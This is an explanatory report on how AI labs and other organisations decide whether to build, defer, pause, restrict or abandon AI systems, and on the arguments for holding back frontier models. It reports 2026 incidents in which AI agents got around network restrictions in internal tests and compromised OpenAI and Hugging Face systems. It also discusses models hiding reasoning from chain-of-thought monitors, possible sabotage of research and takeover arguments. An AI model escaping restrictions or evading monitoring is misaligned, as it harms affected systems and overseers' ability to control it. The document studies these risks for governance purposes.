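# Refraining from AI development or deploying with care, and how AI labs should respond to governance failures

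## The decisions a lab makes between an idea and a public product

An AI lab is an organisation that trains AI models and sells or gives away access to them. The largest labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A lab that sees danger in such a model can refuse to build it, delay it, restrict it, or release it in stages under safeguards, and it can change course partway.

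Public debate usually focuses on the launch, but by then the lab has already made most of its choices. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The earlier decisions they cite include which tests staff ran and which incidents staff classed as minor.

### From not building to deploying with care

Not building a system and deploying it carefully are two ends of a range. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of why organisations drop AI projects, defines non-development as deciding not to build a proposed system, and abandonment as deciding to stop building or using one. Abandonment can happen at any stage, from data collection to long after launch. Chappidi and Singh treat it as neither good nor bad in itself, because it may spare people a system that does not work or end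 a useful one for practical reasons.

Several options lie in between. Deferral postpones a system or a line of research until a stated condition holds, such as the lab being able to protect the model from theft. A pause temporarily halts training, testing or use that is already under way. Unlike deferral, a pause requires someone with the authority to interrupt colleagues' work.

A lab can also build the model without one capability, or finish it and limit who may use it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes gradual release, gated access and hosted access among its release strategies. Under hosted access, the lab runs the model on computers it controls and users send requests, so the lab can monitor the traffic and cut it off. Staged release gives a model to successively larger groups, with a check before each step.

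A lab can defer the public release of a model that its own staff use every day. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision on GPT-4 before releasing it to the public in 2023.

### Eight decisions, and what a lab can take back

A frontier model passes through roughly the following decisions, though labs sometimes skip one or return to it.

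| Decision | Who usually decides | What the lab can still reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the system | Research leads | Everything except the staff time |
| Start training | Research leads, with the chief executive for large budgets | The plan, but not the spending; the lab can delete the model unless someone has stolen a copy |
| Continue training | Research leads, on test results from safety staff | The run, which can stop and resume; the theft risk remains |
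| Use it internally | Research leads and safety staff, under rules that are mostly private | Staff access, but not the code and research the model has already produced |
| Give it to selected outsiders | Chief executive, on advice from safety staff | Their access, but not what they have learned or built |
| Release it publicly | Chief executive, on advice from safety staff and with the board informed | Public access, but not harm already done |
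| Publish the weights | Chief executive, sometimes with the board | Almost nothing |
| Withdraw it | Chief executive, or safety staff in an emergency | The withdrawal itself |

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that training is harder to undo than it looks. Taking a model off a lab's public service ends misuse through that service, and the risks of internal use end when staff stop using the model. But a trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who steals the file has the model, even if the lab has halted the training run. METR acknowledges that this argument depends on weak security. A lab that guards its weights well, or deletes them before a theft, avoids most of the risk. Public release can't be fully undone either, because outsiders can train their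 own models on a public model's answers, a technique called distillation, and keep those models after the lab withdraws the original.

Continuing a training run is also a decision, although a lab can easily make it by default. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Under OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with "High" dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not anyone plans to release it.

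Outsiders know least about a lab's decision to use a model internally, and that decision may matter most. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that labs increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own AI research, with limited outside oversight. Employees can misuse such a model, and METR warns that a model with goals its makers did not intend could sabotage further research. METR therefore wants labs to test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, if not earlier. Companies often respond when customers and journalists complain about a bad public product, but according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), no such pressure corrects a bad internal one, even though internal choices determine what the public gets later.

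Labs may keep their strongest models for internal use and never release them. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. Twenty people's expectations are weak evidence, but the commercial reasoning is plausible. One participant described how a lab could keep its best model internal and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

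Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on who makes the decisions at release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and approve the plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Their explicit approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, executives approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

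These rules cover internal use more loosely. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than any model it has already analysed. By then staff may have been using the model for weeks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is mainly for models the company has released. It applies to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

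Under the same framework, when OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Anyone later deciding whether to withdraw the model can check whether those conditions have arisen. A lab cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, because anyone can copy the file, run it and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that there is also no longer a company in which to place a supervisor.

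### One worry, several answers

Suppose a lab plans a general-purpose model called Heron, and its security staff fear that Heron will learn to break into computer networks without human help.

While Heron is only a proposal, the research leads can take the hacking exercises out of the training plan, though they would lose a selling point and defenders would lose a tool. Before training starts, the chief executive can defer the run until the lab has secured the machines that will hold the weights. Halfway through the run, tests show that Heron's hacking skill is growing anyway, because it is learning from ordinary programming. The lab pauses the run for two weeks while engineers close gaps in the test environment.

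The lab then lets staff use Heron to write code, under monitoring and with no internet connection. The first outsiders to receive it are companies that maintain widely used software, which can use the same dangerous skill to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers have anything similar. The public version follows two months later, with a filter that blocks requests to attack other people's systems. The lab keeps the weights private, since anyone who had them could run Heron without the filter. When users find a way past the filter in the first week, the lab takes Heron offline until it has a fix, but this doesn't undo the theft of any data that intruders took that week.

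A lab that doubted its filter would ever be reliable could reasonably refuse to build Heron at all, but it would have to base that decision on a forecast. At the proposal stage, it knows very little but can undo nearly everything. If it waits for proof, it will have months of test results by launch but be able to undo much less. The people who want to stop early will therefore always have the weaker evidence.

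### Technical failure and governance failure

A technical failure is a fault in the model or the systems around it, such as Heron's filter missing attack requests written in Welsh. A governance failure is a breakdown in the rules, authority, information or incentives meant to keep a lab's decisions safe. If a tester reports the Welsh gap a week before launch, and the launch goes ahead because nobody who read the report had the authority to delay it, that is a governance failure even if no attacker ever tries Welsh.

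Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Institutional control depends on technical control, because a board with the authority to halt a model cannot halt it if the off switch does not work.

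Both kinds of failure can occur in one incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and security tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bypass was a technical failure. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but the company did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. That delay looks like a failure of information inside the company, although it is hard to tell from outside whether a better reporting line would have shortened it, or whether only better tools for reading the traffic would have.

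Governance failures can be small. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of lapses from the first year of its policy, including a round of evaluations that staff finished three days after the company's own deadline. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, said the extra days had improved the tests, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The explanation is reasonable, but a company that relaxes a rule after breaking it is asking for some trust, and future lapses could be more serious.

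### From withheld releases to paused training

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse, and for some years the debate was mostly about whether and how to release finished models. A 2023 call for a six-month pause shifted the debate to training. Later that year labs began publishing safety frameworks, which are rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. OpenAI followed in December with a framework that limited development or deployment according to risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do regardless of rivals from what it recommended for the whole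 industry. That August OpenAI paused parts of its work on a new model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as perhaps the first public case of a lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023 and since signed by more than 31,000 people, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other AI development could continue, but the signatories wanted research to focus on making existing systems safer and easier to interpret. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If labs did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also called for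 new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They cited human cloning and the modification of inherited human genes as precedents for restraint. They also quoted OpenAI's earlier statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had come.

No leading lab paused in response to the letter. This was easy to predict because the pause had to be public, verifiable and joined by all key actors, and no company could arrange that alone. Nobody knew how to demonstrate that the letter's safety standard had been met, either. Three and a half years later, OpenAI still described full safety cases for training as something to build towards. The slowdowns of 2026 were narrower than the pause the letter proposed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that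 OpenAI and Anthropic were giving models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, and that OpenAI had paused some work, but that neither company was stopping.

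## How organisations decide not to build an AI system

Employers, hospitals and government agencies face the same choice as frontier labs, but usually over far more ordinary systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, or a model that predicts which children are at risk of abuse. The usual worry is that the system won't work or will help the organisation at someone else's expense, and only rarely that it will cause a catastrophe.

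These organisations have had little guidance on whether to build at all. In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) observe that most toolkits for responsible AI are designed for projects that someone has already decided to pursue. They give MiDAS, a fraud detection system at Michigan's unemployment agency, as an example of the harm this can cause. The agency used MiDAS for more than two years before realising that over 90% of its fraud flags were wrong.

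### Five reasons not to build

A prediction model learns from past cases to predict a chosen outcome, called its target. Organisations often have no records of the outcome they want to predict, only of a related one. A child welfare agency wants to know which children are in danger, but its files show which families somebody reported. A model trained on those files learns to predict reports, and adding more such files won't help. *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2023) proposes that teams discuss such problems at the very start of a project, together with the policies that will govern the tool. California's Office of Data and Innovation (ODI, 2025) also advises state departments to do an early "gut check" of their data, since the result may change the problem they set out to solve.

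An organisation may also reject a project because something simpler would do. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Baumer and Silberman asked whether "an equally viable low-tech or no-tech approach" existed. One of their examples was a proposal to put temperature sensors in a garden to show where tomatoes would grow best. Somebody would have to build, maintain and eventually dispose of the sensors, while the neighbours already know which spots are warm. The alternative does have to be equally viable, so a paper form that reaches a tenth of the people a chatbot would reach doesn't qualify.

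Objections from the people a system would affect are harder to weigh, because they may rest on a mistake. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, interviewed 16 people at three US agencies. One manager said their agency had built a tool to score reports of child maltreatment for risk, but never used it because a director objected. The director had been a teenage parent from a minority group, had once been called into child services, and doubted that the algorithm would have helped. The manager thought it would have, by rating the family as extremely low risk. The agency could have tested that by running the tool on old cases from similar families.

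In the same interviews, leaders and developers tended to attribute frontline workers' resistance to fear of losing their jobs or ignorance of how the technology worked. But workers who had piloted the tools complained that someone would have to enter the data consistently, on top of their existing work, and that lawyers might quote a low risk score in court to send children back to a home that caseworkers considered violent. Explaining the algorithm better would not address either complaint. Kawakami and colleagues spoke to only four frontline staff, so these objections may not be typical, but an agency can at least record objections in the objector's own words before deciding they are misunderstandings.

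When a system's purpose is wrong, accuracy makes matters worse. The tenants of a Brooklyn apartment complex who fought their landlord's plan for facial recognition are unlikely to have wanted a more accurate version. In their guidebook, Kawakami and colleagues usefully ask what new problems a tool would create if it did its job perfectly. Baumer and Silberman describe a subtler version of the mistake, in which designers replace a hard problem with one that a computer can handle. A carbon calculator can compare a hybrid car with a petrol car, but it does little to make the user consider cycling or taking the bus.

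Finally, the organisation may be unable to maintain or evaluate the system. Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, and an audit called it "bombastic, redundant and non-maintenance-oriented". Chappidi and Singh attribute its abandonment to a lack of technical expertise, which made the system impossible to evaluate. Smaller bodies have this problem before they start a project. A city official told Kawakami and colleagues that AI guidelines often call for staff that cities don't employ, such as an algorithm auditor.

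Not building a system has drawbacks too, because the people who make the decisions now may be slow or biased. One developer in the agency interviews wanted to apply the same accuracy and fairness measures to human decisions as to AI systems. That seems right. An organisation should compare the proposed system with how decisions are made now, including the mistakes people make.

### Why organisations stop in practice

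Chappidi and Singh studied which reasons actually lead organisations to stop. They drew up six categories of factors from about 160 academic and other sources, then applied them to two sets of cases.

They took the first set from the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced list of incidents and controversies involving AI. Of its 2,109 entries in October 2025, 143 described the organisation's response with a word such as "suspension" or "withdrawal". The researchers removed 52, mostly because no AI system was involved or because the organisation had only changed the system or had brought it back. That left 91 cases of abandonment, 77 of them after deployment.

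The second set came from a survey of people who commission, build or oversee AI. Removing eight respondents with no such role left 28 usable responses. These described 12 abandoned systems, 5 that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned, and 23 that respondents considered justified.

| Category | Examples | Incident cases (of 91) | Abandoned survey cases (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
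| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, privacy, misinformation | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Public backlash, employee protest, advice not to build | 48 | 5 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection, liability | 38 | 2 |
| Development problems | Unmeasurable target, poor data, weak performance | 26 | 12 |
| Resource constraints | Too little money, expertise or computing power | 4 | 6 |
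| Organisational dynamics | Changed priorities, no senior sponsor | 3 | 7 |

A case can fall into several categories. The incident counts here come from the paper's text. Its Table 3 gives different counts, with 45 cases for stakeholder feedback, 37 for legal concerns, 23 for development problems and 10 for organisational dynamics. The four largest categories are in the same order in both. The survey counts come from the paper's case-by-case appendix, because Table 3 combines the 12 abandoned systems with the 5 that went ahead.

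The two columns differ largely because they cover different systems. An incident database collects systems that caused public trouble, so most of its systems were already in use and most of the trouble was ethical. If companies drop 900 hiring tools at the planning stage because they lack the data, and withdraw ten after launch because journalists find bias, the database will contain only the ten. Even for those, outsiders writing up the incident can see a protest much more easily than a budget meeting. The 81 cases in 91 therefore can't show that ethical concerns cause most abandonment.

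The survey includes projects that were abandoned without publicity, but it has its own limitations. Chappidi and Singh recruited through professional networks, and half the respondents were in the United States. People who build systems know about bad data and missing sponsors, but they may never hear from a rejected applicant. Respondents also described more continued projects than abandoned ones. The twelve cases show that organisations sometimes stop for mundane reasons, but there are far too few to estimate how often.

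Still, the survey cases suggest that teams could stop sooner. One team that wanted to identify fishing vessels with high-risk labour practices lacked reliable records of offenders, and dropped the project while still defining the problem. Two other teams had trouble establishing the right answers to train on, but did not abandon their projects until the modelling or evaluation stage. In one of the five cases that went ahead, a respondent had warned that a tool for extracting details from leases would produce false information, but the client wanted AI anyway.

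### Pressure from outside and vetoes from inside

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 public campaigns against algorithms. Owners or authorities had abandoned 24 of the systems, and the other 16 were still in use. Comparing the two groups can suggest what helps a campaign succeed. Chappidi and Singh's 91 cases don't allow this comparison because all of them are abandonments.

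A typical campaign begins when critics discover a system or its harm. They gather and publicise evidence and argue with the owner, until the owner or an authority makes a decision and, in the successful cases, winds the system down. Real campaigns skip stages and return to earlier ones. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who often didn't know about them. Stand-alone chatbots were easier to drop than software that other work depended on. After courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to find another way to assess people quickly. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise owners to budget for a back-up plan from the start.

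Publicity seemed to matter a lot. Oregon's human services department had piloted a child welfare model for four years, but halted the pilot two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about such tools. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so publicity may look more decisive in their sample than it is. In most cases, the owner chose to abandon the system. Forcing an unwilling owner to do so through the courts took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

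One person inside an agency can stop a system without any campaign, as the child welfare director did, but not always for a reason that protects the public. Some agency staff told Kawakami and colleagues that lawyers had advised them against developing a new tool because its output might become evidence in a lawsuit against the agency. Such advice could block a tool that would have exposed the agency's own mistakes. One leader avoided the lawyers, complaining that they considered only the risks to families and never the benefits. An agency that relies on informal vetoes will probably reject some good systems as well as bad ones.

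A city government may also have no developers to overrule. Leon, Eslami and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 19 employees across seven US cities, note that governments buy most of their AI tools from outside vendors. Buyers may get little say over how these tools work. One city agency noticed that software for rating road conditions was steering investment towards the city's wealthiest neighbourhoods, and the vendor refused to explain the scores because they were proprietary. Officials at the same agency said that suppliers often add AI features to older software in routine updates without telling the city. A city that asks whether to build an AI system only when it starts a project will miss these systems.

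### Why abandoned systems return

Abandonment is often less permanent than the announcement suggests. Johnson and colleagues call the return of a dropped system "reincarnation". Their main example is PredPol, which sold software that predicted where crime would occur. Palo Alto dropped its contract, but dozens of other US cities still had one. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and continued to maintain versions of the algorithms.

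A vendor that loses one customer has good reason to sell the same software to others, since it has already paid for the software and other customers may still want it. Vendors also often don't pay for the harm their software causes. When courts ruled against the way Arkansas had introduced a care-allocation algorithm, the state paid the whole $460,000 settlement and the organisation that had developed the algorithm paid nothing.

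Other systems return because the organisation stopped only part of the work. Chappidi and Singh found that Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Malta halted a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to run it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed its facial analysis and kept the rest. Several survey respondents expected their organisations to revive abandoned projects once they had more time or staff, or a partner with first-hand knowledge of the work.

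The researchers left systems that were stopped and later brought back out of their 91 cases and don't say how many there were, so nobody can calculate from this work how often this happens. Bringing a system back is not always a failure. A team that stopped work on a chatbot because it had nobody to maintain it has a good reason to start again once it hires someone, but hiring wouldn't resolve residents' objections in principle to a surveillance system. If the original reason was lost when the people who knew it left, their successors can't tell which kind of case they have.

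### A build-or-not procedure

The procedure below orders these tests to catch simple mistakes early. A hypothetical hospital network is short of nurses and wants to buy software to rank applicants.

1. Describe the problem without mentioning AI, and find evidence that it exists. The hospital takes eleven weeks to fill a nursing post, and eight of them go on checking licences and references.
2. Ask what would happen if the system worked perfectly, and whether anyone should want that. Hiring good nurses is a fair purpose, but a perfect ranking would leave the eight weeks of checks untouched.
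3. Compare the simplest alternative with both the proposed system and current practice. An online licence check and a standard reference form would save about five weeks.
4. Name the target and inspect the data. The vendor's model would predict job performance from supervisors' ratings. Each ward uses its own scale, and the hospital has no ratings for anyone it turned away.
5. Ask the people who would use the system or be judged by it, before anyone builds a prototype or signs a contract. Ward managers expect to have to justify every departure from the ranking. Nurses returning from career breaks fear that the model will mark them down, and the vendor won't let the hospital check.
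6. Budget for maintenance, and for working without the system if it fails. The hospital's only analyst has no spare time, and nobody has planned a fallback.
7. Have a named person decide, and record the reasons. The head of personnel rejects the ranking software and approves the licence check.

The record is what makes the decision last. Baumer and Silberman urged designers to describe the options they had abandoned and explain why, and Chappidi and Singh want organisations to set out the conditions for revisiting an abandoned system. Each condition should answer a reason for the refusal. The head of personnel agrees to reopen the question only if all of these hold:

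- The new checks have run for a year, and choosing between applicants is now what delays hiring.
- Every ward has used the same rating form for two years, and supervisors who rate the same nurse usually agree.
- A vendor lets the hospital test its software on past applicants, including people with career breaks, and shows the results to the nurses' representatives.
- The hospital has funded an analyst to maintain the software and a way to hire without it.

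A discount, a new product name or a new head of personnel would not be enough to reopen the decision. The record also covers software the hospital already owns. If the supplier of its applications database adds a ranking feature in an update, the feature stays off until the hospital has reopened the decision on the same four conditions.

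## The case for deferring or restricting frontier AI

People who want frontier labs to hold back think that a lab can't simply reverse a decision about the most capable general-purpose models a year later, and that a wrong decision would do much of its damage outside the lab. By contrast, a hospital that turns down ranking software can change its mind next year, and the damage from a wrong choice stays mostly inside the hospital.

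Advocates of deferring or restricting frontier AI differ in how much they ask for. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that building superintelligence with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially every mental task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

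OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes a milder case in *An Alien Mind*, writing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. OpenAI is trying to automate AI research, so Pachocki has more to lose from a slowdown than most people who call for one.

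### Some harms cannot be undone

1. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail, finding out why and fixing it.
2. Some failures of a very capable model would leave nobody able to fix anything.
3. At present nobody can rule such failures out.
4. So labs should not build models that could fail in this way until somebody can.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the most extreme version. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its goals directly, and a model can score well for reasons that have little to do with what they wanted. While the model is weak, they can notice odd behaviour and retrain it. A model far more capable than its developers might prevent this, because a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.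 The developers' methods would therefore have to work the first time, on a system more powerful than any they had tested. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her as doubting that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. This seems too optimistic, since people often understand values without sharing them. But the book's argument also has a gap, because a model whose goals developers can't guarantee won't necessarily have lethal goals, or be so far ahead of every other system that nobody can stop it. Smaller failures may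 also happen first, which would give people a chance to intervene.

But waiting can be justified even if extinction is far from certain. Suppose waiting a year would cut the chance of an irreversible harm from *p* to *q*, and the harm would be *L* times as bad as losing a year of the model's benefits. Waiting is worthwhile if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than 1. If the harm is 100 times as bad as the lost year, cutting its chance from 2% to 0.5% justifies the wait (the result is 1.5), but cutting it to 1.8% does not (0.2). People mostly argue about how likely and how bad the harm is, but a lab also has to estimate how much waiting would reduce the risk. If *L* is treated as practically infinite, any reduction in risk justifies any delay, so the calculation can't help a lab decide about a particular training run.

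It is unclear how much waiting would help. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that a halt might have to last decades before anyone could safely resume. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment has usually been tied to broader progress on AI. For example, researchers could only start monitoring models' written reasoning once they had built models that reason in writing. If that pattern holds, a lab that stops training better models also slows the research it is waiting for. It could still use the time to secure its weights or plan for emergencies, neither of which requires a stronger model.

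Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's dangerous AI. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up everywhere, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Delay also causes irreversible harm. If a later model would have helped find a treatment, some patients will die waiting for it.

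Other critics object to the attention that catastrophe receives. According to the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, talk of extinction diverts people from the harm that AI already does, and often comes from people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as an argument that such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy and pushes legislation towards future risks. They find no evidence that it caused the investment boom. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Even if talk of extinction does distract people, the danger may be real, and a lab could both fix a biased product and defer a dangerous training run.

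### Labs cannot reliably predict or check dangerous abilities

1. Labs can't reliably forecast which abilities a larger training run will produce.
2. Their tests after the run can't establish that a dangerous ability or goal is absent.
3. If the possible harm is grave, a lab should not create something that it can neither forecast nor check.
4. So labs should hold back larger runs until their forecasts or tests improve.

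Pachocki largely agrees with the two factual premises. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and says the results become harder to interpret as models improve. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and Pachocki doesn't expect one soon without help from more powerful AI.

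OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The company tries not to reward or punish this text during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of it. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. If he is right, a lab's existing tests may get worse while it keeps scaling and waits for better ones.

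The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 illustrate why good behaviour in one area may not show that a model will behave well in another. According to Pachocki, they kept to a rule against manipulating people while doing other things that clearly went against the values they had learned elsewhere. Training seems to have taught them something about values, but a test for manipulation alone would probably have given the lab false reassurance.

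The argument is weaker where it rests on ignorance as evidence of danger. Drug companies can't predict every effect of a new compound either, and regulators let them learn through small trials. Labs' ignorance is also partial. METR wants labs to forecast what a model will be able to do and to avoid developing models that their safeguards can't handle, which would be pointless if forecasts were worthless. But the drug comparison is limited, because a model that escapes or leaks during testing can affect people who never volunteered, whereas a small drug trial exposes only its participants.

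Decision-makers also need to understand the evidence they are given. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that rushed teams can now use AI to write a coherent safety case that no human properly understands. They propose that decision-makers demonstrate their understanding by explaining, reasoning about, challenging and revising the case for a system and predicting how it will behave, and that they record what they do not understand. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They devised tests of understanding but did not give them to anyone, so it is not known whether chief executives would agree to take them or would pass.

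### A check at release comes too late

1. A check at release mainly protects against harm from public use.
2. Thieves, employees or the model itself can cause grave harm before release.
3. So a lab needs checks before training and internal use, and should not train a model that it can't contain.

METR notes that testing before release is standard for products such as cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger the people who use them and so pose little risk to the public before release. For the most capable models, METR prefers a comparison with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where researchers need strong security long before deployment.

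When METR published this in January 2025, much of it was a warning about future models. By the end of 2026 there was more evidence. OpenAI's agents got out of their restrictions during internal training and tests, before any public release of the model was at issue. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The tests themselves produced this dangerous knowledge, without a thief or a disobedient model, so a release check could not have prevented it.

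Checking earlier means relying more on forecasts, which raises the previous difficulty again. METR also considers a check at release probably still necessary. Customers will try things that staff didn't think of, and a model that is safe when used by a few hundred monitored employees may not be safe when used by millions of strangers.

Delaying a launch does not answer METR's argument if the lab's own staff can use the model freely. It could also worsen the concentration of power, because only the lab would have the model's abilities. METR warns that highly capable models might give labs immense power. It also warns that secrecy leaves the public unprepared. For example, people who don't know that AI can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene may believe suspicious pictures they could otherwise question. METR accepts that secrecy sometimes helps security, so it asks labs to disclose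 dangerous abilities and their plans for handling them, but not everything about a model.

### The people at risk have not agreed to it

1. Nobody should impose a grave risk on others without their agreement, or the agreement of an institution that answers to them.
2. Frontier labs impose such a risk on people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders.
3. Neither those people nor such an institution has agreed.
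4. So labs should hold back until one of them has.

A lab may need the public's consent even if it is right that its model will do more good than harm, just as a surgeon who is right about an operation still has to ask the patient. METR objects that labs which develop models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent, and the Statement on Superintelligence makes public support a condition of developing superintelligence.

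Societies don't ask for everybody's consent to every risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians under traffic rules that pedestrians never individually agreed to. The argument therefore depends on the risk being "grave", and someone who shares Mitchell's doubts about catastrophe can reject the second premise. Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a treatment. Since eight billion people will never agree unanimously, some institution has to decide for them.

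That institution may itself be dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these reduce competition and leave society vulnerable to a few points of failure. Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt, rate its risk of locking in a harmful regime as medium, the same as under today's light regulation. They rate the risk as high if the US government races to build the technology itself. These ratings are their judgements, but they suggest that a halt would not solve the problem of concentrated power even on its supporters' assumptions.

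Some restraint already happens without much public consent. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. An elected government has more right than a company to make such decisions, but voters can't judge decisions they don't know about, and a rejected lab can't easily show that officials were mistaken or favouring a competitor.

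The consent argument therefore supports openness more directly than it supports a ban. If a government publicly approved a dangerous training run after hearing from people who opposed it, that would meet the objection about consent, even though the run might still be a terrible idea.

### Ban, deferral and narrower limits

Someone who accepts all four arguments still has to decide what to hold back, and for how long.

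A lasting ban makes sense for someone who thinks no evidence likely to appear in the next few decades would make the system acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this position on superintelligence. Barnett and Scher would allow development to resume once the field has "justified confidence" that it can proceed without catastrophe, but if that takes decades, the condition is much like a ban for the people running a lab today. Barnett and Scher distinguish halting development from building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. A government could build the switch without deciding to use it, so it is a more realistic request to make of people who doubt the danger.

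Deferral makes sense for someone who can say what evidence is missing. The Statement on Superintelligence is worded as a deferral, although many people read it as a ban. Its conditions are hard to apply because the signatories didn't say who would declare a scientific consensus or how much public support is enough. A lab also can't be sure beforehand which training run would produce superintelligence, so it might learn only afterwards that it had done so. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Someone would then at least be responsible for judging whether a lab had met the standards.

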